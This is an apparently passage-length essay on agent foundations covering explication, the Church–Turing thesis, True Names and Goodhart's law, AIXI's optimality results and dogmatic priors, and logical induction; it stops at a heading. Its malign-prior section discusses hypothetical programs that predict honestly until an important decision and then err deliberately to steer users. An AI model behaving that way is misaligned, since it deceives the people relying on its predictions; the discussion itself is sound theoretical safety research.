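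Pinder thinks Carnap's idea of fruitfulness is too narrow. Astronomers redefined "planet" after they found Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto. Their definition excludes both objects, and it was useful because it let them classify things in a principled way, not because it led to laws. Pinder would therefore judge a concept by how well it serves the aim people had in introducing it. *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization* (2014) suggests that a formalism can also be fruitful by helping people discover things. Either standard suits agent foundations better than counting theorems, since someone could prove any number of theorems about a useless definition.

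### Whether explication changes the subject

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication doesn't solve philosophical problems. Someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand that concept, he argued, and to offer a scientific one instead is "to change the subject".

Pinder reconstructs the argument with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say just one of them is wrong, so apparently the plate is neither. To solve this puzzle, you have to find the faulty step and explain why it seemed sound. If you replace "warm" with "has a high temperature", the puzzle doesn't arise, because a thermometer will show that somebody is mistaken, but you still don't know what was wrong with the original argument or why it was tempting.

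Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. He compared explication to a bacteriologist's use of a microtome, a machine for cutting very thin slices, which no one would call an evasion of the question of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, who otherwise defends explication, answered that Strawson's problem is about ordinary language itself, while the bacteriologist's was never about the pocketknife. Carnap also held that many philosophical problems arise from vague language and should disappear. That may be true of some, but it needs an argument in each case.

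Maher's better reply is to keep both concepts. You work out the answer for the exact concept, which is evidence about the vague one if the two have matched well elsewhere. You can also translate the proof into ordinary terms and see whether it still convinces you. Pinder agrees that this escapes the charge of changing the subject, but you still have to explain how the two concepts correspond. Strawson thought that giving this explanation was most of the task. A bridge claim rests on that explanation, so a theorem about trading strategies can bear on how sure to be of a digit of pi, provided somebody argues for the connection.

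Experiments can supply some of that argument. Jonah Schupbach proposed a measure of how well a hypothesis h explains evidence e:

[Pr(h | e) − Pr(h | not e)] / [Pr(h | e) + Pr(h | not e)]

He told people how many black and white balls were in each of two urns. He then drew balls from one urn without revealing which, and asked after each draw how well each urn would explain the results. On average, his measure came closer to their ratings than any rival measure did. This is good evidence about what people mean by a good explanation. The method would be less helpful for ideal reasoning, because people's ordinary judgements may be part of what needs correcting.

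### The Church–Turing thesis

Computability is probably the best example of a definition capturing an informal idea. Informally, a function on the whole numbers is computable if a person could work out any of its values by following fixed instructions, without ingenuity and with as much time and paper as she needs. The Church–Turing thesis is that these are exactly the functions a Turing machine can compute.

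In 1936, when a "computer" was usually a person, Alan Turing imagined one writing symbols in the squares of a long paper tape. She can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. For a similar reason, only finitely many of her states of mind matter. She can take in a limited number of squares at a glance, and what she does next depends only on the symbols she sees and her state of mind. Turing broke her work into small steps. Each step changes at most one symbol or moves her attention a limited distance, and may also change her state of mind. A machine with a finite table of instructions can copy every such step, so it can compute whatever she can.

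Other people had defined the same class of functions in different ways. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of other functions, while Kurt Gödel, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. IssaRice's *Comparison of intuitive notions of computability and proof*, a page on a personal wiki, distinguishes the agreement between these definitions from a simpler kind of evidence, the long list of familiar functions that turn out to be computable in the formal sense.

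A list of examples is weak evidence by itself that a definition captures an informal idea. In the 1920s logicians were studying the functions now called primitive recursive, which you can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. These include addition, multiplication, powers and nearly everything else that people want to calculate. Then Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that anyone can compute by following simple rules, but which grows too fast to be primitive recursive. Agreement between independent definitions is stronger evidence, though they could still share a mistake. Gödel was not satisfied with Church's proposed definition of computability until he saw Turing's analysis, which gives a reason why the definition should not leave out any computable function.

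Even so, the thesis may be right about which functions are computable without explaining what computability is. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but thinks analyses based on Turing's work are circular. Turing machines operate on symbols, so you need a notation before you can say which function on numbers a machine computes. Suppose the numerals for programs that halt begin with a 1, and the numerals for the rest begin with a 0. A trivial machine could then "compute" which programs halt by reading one symbol. To rule this notation out, you have to require that the notation be computable, which assumes the concept you wanted to analyse.

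### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Logicians have long disagreed about whether the thesis can be proved. The usual view was that it can't, because a proof needs exact concepts and the informal concept of "computable" isn't exact. But Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, thought that Turing had proved a theorem about what a person can calculate by routine. Elliott Mendelson argued in 1990 that half of the thesis is easy to prove, since a person can follow a Turing machine's instructions by hand.

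In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel showed how to combine such informal steps with a theorem. His example was logical validity. Informally, a sentence is valid if it is true whatever its non-logical words mean and whatever things it is about. Kreisel compared this with two exact concepts:

1. If the standard rules of logic prove a sentence, it is informally valid. We accept this because we can see that each rule leads from truths only to truths.
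2. If a sentence is informally valid, it is true in every structure built out of sets. This holds because those structures are among the things a sentence might be about.
3. If a sentence is true in every structure built out of sets, the standard rules prove it. This is Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" range over things but not over properties of things.

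These premises form a cycle of implications, so provability, informal validity and truth in every set structure apply to exactly the same sentences. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because a sentence can be about all the sets there are, which are too many to form a set. It might have been true in every set structure and still false when interpreted as being about all sets. The completeness theorem is the only premise with a formal proof, but the other two are much easier to accept than the conclusion.

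A squeezing argument for computability begins with Mendelson's half of the thesis. The next premise is that any informally computable function can be computed by a very general kind of procedure that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii defined in the 1950s. The procedure's memory can be a network that changes shape, but each step rewrites only a part of limited size. A theorem shows that Turing machines can compute everything these procedures can. Anyone who still doubts the thesis has to describe a routine calculation in which a single step depends on or changes an unlimited amount of memory.

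### Open texture

A squeezing argument assumes that the informal concept was definite enough for its premises to be true or false. Stewart Shapiro, who discusses the question in *Proving Things About the Informal* (2015), thinks that computability was not that definite before the 1930s. He borrows the idea of *open texture* from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A concept has open texture if its established use leaves some possible cases undecided. In an example from Imocrante and Zanetti's *Why Open Texture?*, our definition of a cat does not settle whether a giant cat would still be a cat.

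In 1900, ordinary usage didn't settle whether a function is computable if working out its values takes longer than the sun will last. Turing and his contemporaries chose to ignore limits on time and paper, which gave them a clean theory. Complexity theorists later took those limits into account and developed a different theory, in which polynomial time plays a central part. On Shapiro's view, the work of the 1930s sharpened the concept of computability, much as the argument over Euler's formula sharpened "polyhedron". Mathematicians today find the Church–Turing thesis almost impossible to doubt partly because they learned the sharpened concept.

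Philosophers disagree about how far open texture extends into mathematics. Shapiro and Roberts (2021), in *Open Texture and Mathematics*, connect mathematics' resistance to open texture with the importance of rigorous proof. According to Zayton, they hold that rigorously defined concepts have no open texture, while Fenner Tanswell thinks that mathematical concepts do. For computability, Shapiro's account is compatible with the squeezing argument. Accepting the argument's premises settles the open cases, and the theorem then shows that only one class of functions remains.

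Altair offers Turing's work as a model for agent foundations because Turing found the right definition of computation by thinking rather than by experiment. (Turing's 1936 paper was about whether a mechanical procedure could decide every question in logic, although Altair describes him as trying to build better computers.) One critic replies that computation may be an exception, and that people remember the ideas that formalised well and forget the others. Another reader points out that Einstein, Shannon and others also reached basic concepts by thought. These examples show that the approach can succeed, but not how often it does. Computability also had three independent definitions that agreed, while agent foundations is still looking for its definitions.

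### True Names

Carnap's criteria are about concepts that people use in good faith, but a definition may have to withstand somebody who exploits its gaps. Wentworth retells a story about Soviet planners who rewarded a nail factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got heavy lumps. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people optimise for it. Wentworth worries that a powerful AI would optimise much harder than a factory.

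John Wentworth wants researchers to look for *True Names*, mathematical formulations that keep matching the intended idea under strong optimisation. His example is zero mutual information. If a radio signal is independent of a secret, better statistics won't help an eavesdropper learn the secret from the signal. In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?* he gives temperature, force, continuity and probability as further examples. His "acid test" for a definition is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever meets it also has the other properties we expect of the idea.

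Carnap and Wentworth both count temperature as a success, but their standards differ. Carnap wanted a definition to match the informal concept in most of the cases that had come up so far. Wentworth wants it to match in whatever cases an optimiser might seek out, including ones that nobody has thought of. If a law protects "fish" and a court adopts the zoologists' definition, whalers can ignore the law, however useful that definition is in biology. Exactness doesn't help here, since zero correlation is as exact as zero mutual information. (Wentworth first called True Names "precise" and changed the word to "robust" after a reader objected.) Wentworth's acid test resembles Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness, because it depends on what else follows from the definition. But Carnap allowed several good replacements for one concept, while Wentworth expects to find the same True Name in many instances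 of it.

Some readers objected to the mutual information example, and one pointed out that two signals can each be uninformative and still reveal a secret together. Suppose the secret and the device's electricity use are independent random bits, and the radio signal is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The radio signal and the electricity use are each independent of the secret, but anyone who observes both can work out the secret. The definition can be repaired by requiring that the secret be independent of *everything* the eavesdropper observes, taken together. This repair is lemma-incorporation, and it shows that even Wentworth's best example depended on a hidden lemma.

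Another reader argued that zero mutual information is unattainable, and that no finite sample could confirm it anyway. If you flip two fair coins three times each and both land heads, heads, tails, the sample shows mutual information even though the coins are independent. Wentworth answered that a good approximation is enough, provided that it is good everywhere. Suppose that a measure v is always within ε of the true value u. Let a be the option that maximises v, and let b be the one that maximises u. Then

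u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

If a measure is within ε of the true value everywhere, maximising it loses at most 2ε of true value, so Goodhart's law is a serious problem only when the measure is badly wrong somewhere. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how to establish that a measure is good everywhere. As one commenter explains, the right definition protects you against clever uses of the channels you know about, but it doesn't reveal channels you missed, such as a device leaking information through its vibrations.

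Readers also doubted that True Names exist for the ideas that matter most to Wentworth, such as human values. He replied that biology had looked hopelessly messy to him until he learned more about it, and he accepted that repeated failure by capable people would count against his view. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an unfinished post from June 2026, argues that failing to reach the field's goal doesn't prove the goal impossible.

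Not every definition has to be a True Name. Minimax helps people understand chess even though no one can run it, and an opponent who exploits a chess program's shortcuts doesn't refute minimax. Wentworth's test is right for a definition that someone will use as a target for a powerful system or as a guarantee against one.

### What to ask of a formal result

When someone says that a theorem captures an informal idea, these standards lead to six questions:

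- Do they claim agreement, a necessary condition, joint satisfiability or a useful simplification?
- Does the definition get any clear case wrong, and if so, what do we gain in exchange?
- Could something that plainly doesn't fit the idea still meet the definition?
- Which informal premises connect the idea to the definition, and are they easier to accept than the conclusion?
- Was the idea definite enough to have one right answer, or would another definition have been just as reasonable?
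- Will anything optimise against the definition, and does it still match the idea when that happens?

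## Optimality results for AIXI and universal induction

A definition of ideal reasoning is of little use if foolish reasoners also satisfy it, or if an arbitrary choice determines who satisfies it. Both problems arose in the theory of AIXI, the ideal agent Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gets its beliefs from a prediction method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The theorems about prediction have held up much better than those about action.

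### Solomonoff's predictor

Suppose you watch a sequence of 0s and 1s and try to predict each bit before it comes, knowing nothing about its source. Solomonoff's idea was to consider every source that a program could describe and to give more weight to those with short descriptions. You first choose a *universal Turing machine*, which is a machine that can run any program, much as you might choose a programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(ν) of a source ν is the length in bits of its shortest description on that machine. The *universal prior* gives a string x the probability

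ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability of x if ν is the source, and the sum runs over all the sources. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, you divide the ξ of "x followed by 1" by ξ(x). This is ordinary Bayesian learning with an enormous set of hypotheses.

To see why it works, suppose the source prints a fixed sequence and has a description of 10 bits. Its weight is 2^(−10), or 1/1024, so ξ never gives the actual sequence a probability below 1/1024, however long the sequence gets. That probability is the product of the probabilities ξ gave to each successive bit. The predictor makes a mistake only when ξ gives the actual next bit a probability of ½ or less, which at least halves the product. Eleven mistakes would push the product below 1/1024, so the predictor makes at most ten. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give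 the general rule that it makes at most K(x) errors on a computable sequence x.

For a random source μ, let pₜ be the true probability that bit t is a 1, given the bits before it, and let qₜ be the probability that ξ gives it. Solomonoff's bound is

Σ E[(qₜ − pₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

where E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce. The proof starts from the fact that ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). If you score predictions by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, then ξ's total score is worse than μ's by at most K(μ) bits, as Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows. A standard inequality then turns this into a limit on squared errors. Measured in natural logarithms, the expected loss at each step is at least 2(qₜ − pₜ)², and one bit is ln 2 natural units.

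For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 34.7 over infinitely many predictions. The errors must therefore eventually become tiny, but the theorem doesn't determine when. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the predictor isn't guaranteed to get any of the first m bits right.

Some of Solomonoff's admirers claim much more than this. In a passage Sterkenburg quotes, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write that the method "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the philosophical problem of induction, the question of what justifies us in expecting the future to resemble the past.

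### What the predictor depends on

The complexity of a source depends on the choice of machine, but by the *invariance theorem*, switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. The error bound therefore holds for any machine, up to a constant. Sterkenburg points out, however, that for a given sequence this constant can be made arbitrarily large by choosing a machine on which the sequence has a very short program. Two people using different machines may therefore make different near-term predictions, even though they will agree in the long run.

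No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence in which every bit is one that the predictor gave a probability of ½ or less. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor, so the pattern is computable, but the predictor never learns it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this argument against Carnap's inductive logic in 1963.

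Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin tried to avoid this by widening the set of sources. They included sources whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, and whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 because a program can stop producing output. The universal prior belongs to this wider set, but its predictions don't, because they are ratios of two such probabilities and are only limit-computable. Sterkenburg considers what using such a predictor would involve. You can't wait forever for its probabilities to settle, so you have to stop at some point. If a program decides when to stop, your predictions are computable and Putnam's argument applies to them. If no program could decide this, you aren't following a method anyone could carry out.

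Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds that the standard replies to these two problems conflict. The reply about the choice of machine is that different universal priors converge as data accumulate, and the reply about uncomputability is that we can use computable approximations. But computable approximations to the universal prior don't always converge.

Solomonoff's method is often said to justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg accepts the theorem but doubts that it supports this conclusion. The predictor learns because every source in the set has some positive weight, and the proof would also work with other positive weights, though the size of the bound for each source would change.

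### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches, whereas AIXI also acts. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probability of each series of percepts for each series of actions, and a *policy* is a rule that chooses an action for every possible history. The value V(π, ν) is the total reward that policy π can expect in ν, with later rewards usually counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI is the policy that maximises

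Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν).

It averages over all the environments, giving simple ones more weight, and chooses the actions that do best on average.

The informal claim is that nothing could be more intelligent than AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI's original purpose as a formal gold standard for artificial general intelligence with almost no parameters to set. Several theorems seemed to support the claim. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is the sum above, so AIXI gets the highest possible score. Hutter also proved that AIXI's expectations about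 the results of its own policy become accurate over time.

Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense, partly because it fails to explore. Leike and Hutter examined the remaining optimality results in 2015.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Suppose an agent always presses the left button, and some rival does at least as well in every environment and better in one. The two policies must differ, so there is a history after which the agent presses left and the rival presses right. An environment can reproduce the percepts in that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the next press is left and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable because a program for it has to store only a finite history and one action. The agent does better there than the rival, which contradicts the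 assumption, so no such rival exists.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Every other policy is too, including one that always presses left, because each policy has what Leike and Hutter call "buddy environments", which reward that policy and punish others.

Pareto optimality is nearly as easy for predictors to achieve. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that the universal prior is Pareto optimal. But if the class includes every computable sequence, so is a predictor that is always certain the next bit will be 1. Any rival must give 1 less than full probability after some string of bits, so it does worse on the sequence that continues the shortest such string with 1s forever. Solomonoff's predictor is distinguished by its error bound, since the always-1 predictor keeps making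 mistakes forever if the bits are all 0. AIXI has no comparable bound on the reward it misses.

### A prior that makes AIXI obey

A universal prior only has to give every environment some positive weight, and Leike and Hutter show how much freedom this leaves. Take any computable policy π, which could be a foolish one. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as the original mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell". Then choose a small number ε and form a new mixture:

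ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Every environment still has positive weight, so ξ′ is as much a universal prior as ξ was. Suppose ε is 0.01. While the agent follows π, the two parts of the mixture give every percept the same probability, so their relative weights never change and the threat of hell keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε), about 99 percent. An agent that disobeys can therefore expect at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. An agent that obeys can expect whatever π would earn under ξ. As long as that is more than 0.01, AIXI follows π and never takes the one disobedient action that would show the threat is empty.

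They call this the *dogmatic prior*. In one of their examples, AIXI earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then earns an average of 1/3, while somebody tossing a coin would earn 1/2. (If AIXI cares only about the next reward, it does succeed at this task, because a threat about later rewards doesn't affect it.)

They also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. On the machine that defines this prior, every program begins with m extra bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all possible values of these bits, every sequence of actions produces the same percepts with the same probability. All policies are therefore optimal, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

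### What happens to the intelligence score

The Legg–Hutter score weights environments by the same prior as AIXI, so changing the prior can change the score, the agent or both. AIXI built with a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy scores close to the minimum under the original prior. AIXI can also score badly if only the score's prior changes. Suppose that prior gives 99 percent of its weight to an environment that gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The policy of doing nothing can score as close to the maximum as desired under a suitably chosen universal prior.

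These results are consistent with the earlier theorem that AIXI gets the highest score when the score and the agent use the same prior, but that theorem nearly restates Hutter's definition of AIXI. AIXI also still learns to predict the results of its own policy. A dogmatic AIXI predicts exactly what it will earn by following that policy, and is badly wrong only about what would happen if it stopped. Leike and Hutter accept all of these results and conclude that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence, because every remaining optimality result for it is either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine.

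Prediction differs because it requires no exploration. Solomonoff's predictor observes the next bit whatever it predicted, so the effect of bad initial weights eventually fades. But AIXI observes only the results of its own actions, so a bad prior can prevent it from ever collecting the evidence against that prior.

### Better priors and more exploration

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior. One reader of *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a post about the result, argued that an agent with a good prior will explore as much as it should, and that forcing an agent with a bad prior to explore for a while won't reliably save it, because the prior could still include disasters that come later. The prior is indeed at fault, but then somebody has to say which priors are good, and AIXI was appealing because it seemed to make this unnecessary.

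Leike and Hutter considered ruling out unnatural machines by requiring that a machine and some reference machine can imitate each other with short programs. This excludes the indifference prior, because its machine needs m extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. With ε at 0.01, its machine needs only seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. To imitate the dogmatic prior's machine, the ordinary one needs a program that contains a description of π, which is short if π is "do nothing". In any case, the requirement only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. Markus Müller had tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by looking for a stable average over all machines, weighted by how easily they simulate one another, but no such average exists.

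Restricting or enlarging the set of environments doesn't always help either. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the dogmatic prior to classes that don't contain their own mixture. It pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically until the agent deviates from the prescribed policy, and gives the twin much more weight. However, an agent that maximises expected reward does eventually act optimally in environments where it can always recover from its mistakes, provided it also becomes more and more far-sighted.

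Another repair is to make the agent explore more, and *Thompson sampling* is a simple way to do this. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a hundred would come from the ordinary part of the mixture. Sooner or later such a draw would lead the agent to disobey, and it would learn that nothing terrible happens. In 2016 Leike, Tor Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved that Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal* in the mean, meaning that the expected gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. This holds for every environment in the class and doesn't depend on the choice of machine. Lattimore's earlier agent, BayesExp, has a similar property.

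Asymptotic optimality is also too easy to meet. It compares the agent's value with the best value achievable from the agent's current situation. If the agent is in a trap that gives almost no reward and has no way out, no policy could do better from there, so the gap is close to zero. Leike and Hutter raised this objection in 2015, and added that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it knows they are likely to be extremely harmful. Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on an arbitrary prior, but it ignores any damage the agent does while it learns. Leike and Hutter left open what a good standard would be.

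### What AIXItl can compute

AIXI isn't even limit-computable, although programs can approach policies that do almost as well. Hutter defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose each action. Each program must also output an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its reward, and throws out the programs for which it finds none. Before each action, it runs the remaining programs and follows the one with the highest estimate.

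There are about 2^l programs of that length, so each action takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, on top of the initial search for proofs. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about as much text as one longish sentence. If l = 1,000, then

2^1000 ≈ 1.07 × 10^301,

and AIXItl needs about 10^301 times t steps for every action. A computer that had performed a billion billion operations per second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10^35. Even with t set to 1, it could by now have finished a single action for l of about 118 bits, or fifteen characters.

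No program can compute AIXI, even on better hardware, whereas AIXItl is computable and the only obstacle to running it is the amount of computation required. Judged by those proved estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that passes the proof test.

But AIXItl itself exceeds those limits, because it takes vastly more than t steps. Similarly, Solomonoff's predictor is compared with computable predictors but isn't computable itself. We would expect AIXItl to outperform its competitors when it uses 10^301 times as much computation. The theorem gives no reason to think that AIXItl uses this computation well, so we can't learn from it what a bounded agent should do with a fixed amount of computation.

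### Leaving AIXI out of its own world

The objections so far have used AIXI's own definitions, but another is that the whole framework describes the wrong situation. Like Alexei, the video-game player in *Embedded Agency*, AIXI sends actions to an environment and receives percepts, but nothing that happens in the environment can alter how it chooses. All its hypotheses are easier to compute than AIXI itself, so none of them contains AIXI. A robot running something like AIXI might therefore not understand that damage to its processor would change its behaviour.

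Defenders reply that AIXI can consider environments in which some action leads to blank observations and zero reward forever. That would be enough to make it avoid the action, even if it doesn't understand that the action would kill it. The reply works for death, provided that AIXI gets some evidence of the danger beforehand. It works less well for damage that leaves the robot running but makes it choose badly, because AIXI plans as if it will keep choosing well.

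The natural repair is to let the same programs explain both the agent's actions and its percepts. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter could find no proof, so they analysed it under the name *joint AIXI*. In one environment, each reward repeats the agent's action, so pressing 1 earns 1 and pressing 0 earns 0. A person would notice this in seconds, and AIXI's usual mixture learns it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the joint mixture fails to learn it for some sequences of actions, in the sense that the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero.

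No program can produce the series of actions in question, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI, which chooses its own actions, would ever choose these, so the result is not yet a refutation. Wyeth and Hutter also found that the failure disappears for every deterministic environment if you rescale the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1. What most people took to be an obvious defect is therefore partly real, partly repairable and partly an open problem. In *AIXI Agent foundations*, Cole Wyeth makes a research programme of this kind of work. He proposes to state the informal complaints about AIXI rigorously, and expects that many of the problems they describe can be repaired or won't arise in practice.

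Other researchers have built universal agents that do model themselves. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its later actions, plans only one step ahead, and eventually performs as well as AIXI. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) objects that Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the environment, so it doesn't treat itself as part of the world. This matters when the world contains similar agents, whose choices may be evidence about Self-AIXI's own.

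The 2025 paper's agents instead model themselves as part of the environment. To do this, they need hypotheses that can include agents as powerful as themselves. The paper gets these from *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same device, and from a new variant of these oracles. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, an earlier agent of this kind, mainly because one such oracle is limit-computable, so programs can approximate the agent. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

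### Whether the universal prior is malign

The dogmatic prior is a trap that someone has to construct deliberately, but in a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the ordinary universal prior may already contain unintended traps. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) is a well-known explanation of the argument.

Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will record, and bases important decisions on the predictions. A program that predicts the recording by modeling the universe has to contain the laws of physics and then pick out this camera from everything else. Specifying the camera may take many more bits than specifying the physics.

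A different short program could simulate another universe with simple laws, where life evolves and a civilisation arises. Its members work out that people elsewhere might be using the universal prior, and they want to influence those people's decisions. So they make an easily located part of their universe display the correct camera data until an important decision, then display whatever will lead the user to do what they want.

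If their program is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, it starts with about a million times as much weight. Both programs predict the early data perfectly, so, as with the dogmatic prior, no observation before the decision can distinguish them or change that ratio.

Solomonoff's bound holds even if Christiano is right. A program that makes a false prediction loses most of its weight, so the deceptions can't go on forever. But for a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound permits a total squared error of about 347, and nothing prevents the errors from falling on the predictions that matter most.

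The argument depends heavily on what the simulated civilisation could know. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic objects that its members can't observe which parts of their universe the program outputs, so they can only guess, and no amount of intelligence will make their guesses better than chance. Christiano accepts this limit but denies that it defeats the argument. He replies that they could try many channels at once, such as by arranging matter into star-sized patterns, running extreme physics experiments or building a quadrillion cameras. He adds that an ordinary camera is also an unlikely thing for a program to output, and that nobody designed it to be easy to find. He concedes that the ordinary camera has the advantage of appearing earlier in history and in a less crowded world.

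The writer nostalgebraist raised a related objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The simulated people live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the universal prior, and it is unclear how they could know it well enough to exploit it. The argument works only if understanding the prior takes less computational power than using it. One reply was that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. This is a fair point about ordinary problems, but it doesn't establish that the gap exists for this one.

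In November 2024 David Matolcsi argued, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, that a more general argument can replace this argument without relying on Solomonoff induction. If he is right, the problem is not specific to the universal prior and is less clearly a defect, since someone with good reason to think she may be in a simulation should take the simulators into account.

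Wyeth used to defend the universal prior in much this way. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (April 2025), he explains that he partly changed his mind because Solomonoff induction takes no account of its own place in the world. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is probably a machine or an animal somewhere inside it. The universal prior has no such bias, so it treats data from inside a star or a dust cloud as possible too, and an honest program has to use bits to rule them out. A civilisation that cares only about influencing decision-makers gets that information with almost no extra bits. On this account, the malign hypotheses become a problem because the universal prior leaves the predictor out of the world.

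Wyeth still thinks the argument depends on many assumptions. The other universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and have room for enormous computations. Its inhabitants must care about people they will never meet, and may have to coordinate with rival civilisations that have the same idea. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, although he finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument. That seems reasonable. Leike and Hutter constructed their bad priors and proved what AIXI would do with them, but nobody has exhibited a malign program or shown that one outweighs the honest program for any real camera.

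One commenter on Wyeth's post prefers to avoid the problem by averaging only over programs below a fixed length and running time. This predictor is computable, and it satisfies a version of Solomonoff's bound that compares it only with programs within the same limits. Another commenter objected that time limits will usually exclude an accurate simulation of our universe, so the search might settle on a program that is a clever predictor with goals of its own. Such a program could predict correctly until an important occasion and then err deliberately. The second commenter offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how bounds on prediction error could rule this out.

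## Logical induction and guarantees that hold only in the limit

Solomonoff's predictor has every program's predictions from the start, so it has to learn which program is producing its data but never has to work out what a program does. Logical induction is a theory of reasoners without this advantage. They know the axioms of arithmetic and have to form opinions about what follows from them before anyone has found the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many good properties for such a reasoner from a single condition on its betting, but none of these properties determines what the reasoner will believe on any particular day.

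### A market in sentences

Every sentence in a formal language has a share, which is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each "day", or step of the computation, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents for a conjecture means that the reasoner gives it a probability of 75 percent. A slow *deductive process* outputs theorems over time. For example, by day n it might have output every sentence that has a proof from the axioms of at most n characters.

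A *trader* is a program that writes out a trading strategy each day. Its running time can grow only polynomially with the number of the day. The strategy is a formula that turns current and past prices into orders. Suppose a sentence costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 50. One strategy buys a tenth of a share of whichever is cheaper and sells a tenth of a share of the other. It gains a cent whether or not the sentence is true.

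To value a trader's holdings before the truth comes out, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every "world" W, meaning every way of calling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems published so far and with the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". If Tᵢ is what the trader bought and sold on day i, including the cash, then its possible fortunes are

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, and W agrees with the theorems published by day n }.

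The trader *exploits* the market if these numbers are bounded below but not above. A *logical inductor* is a computable market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader can be down by at most $4.50 before then. From then on, it makes a guaranteed 50 cents on every share, so its profit grows without limit.

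A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone, and a trader spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", those shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

The limit on losses matters because some sentences are never proved or disproved. If a trader bought a share in one of these every day, there would always be a world in which all its shares pay. Without the limit, this would count as exploitation.

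### Beliefs that outpace proofs

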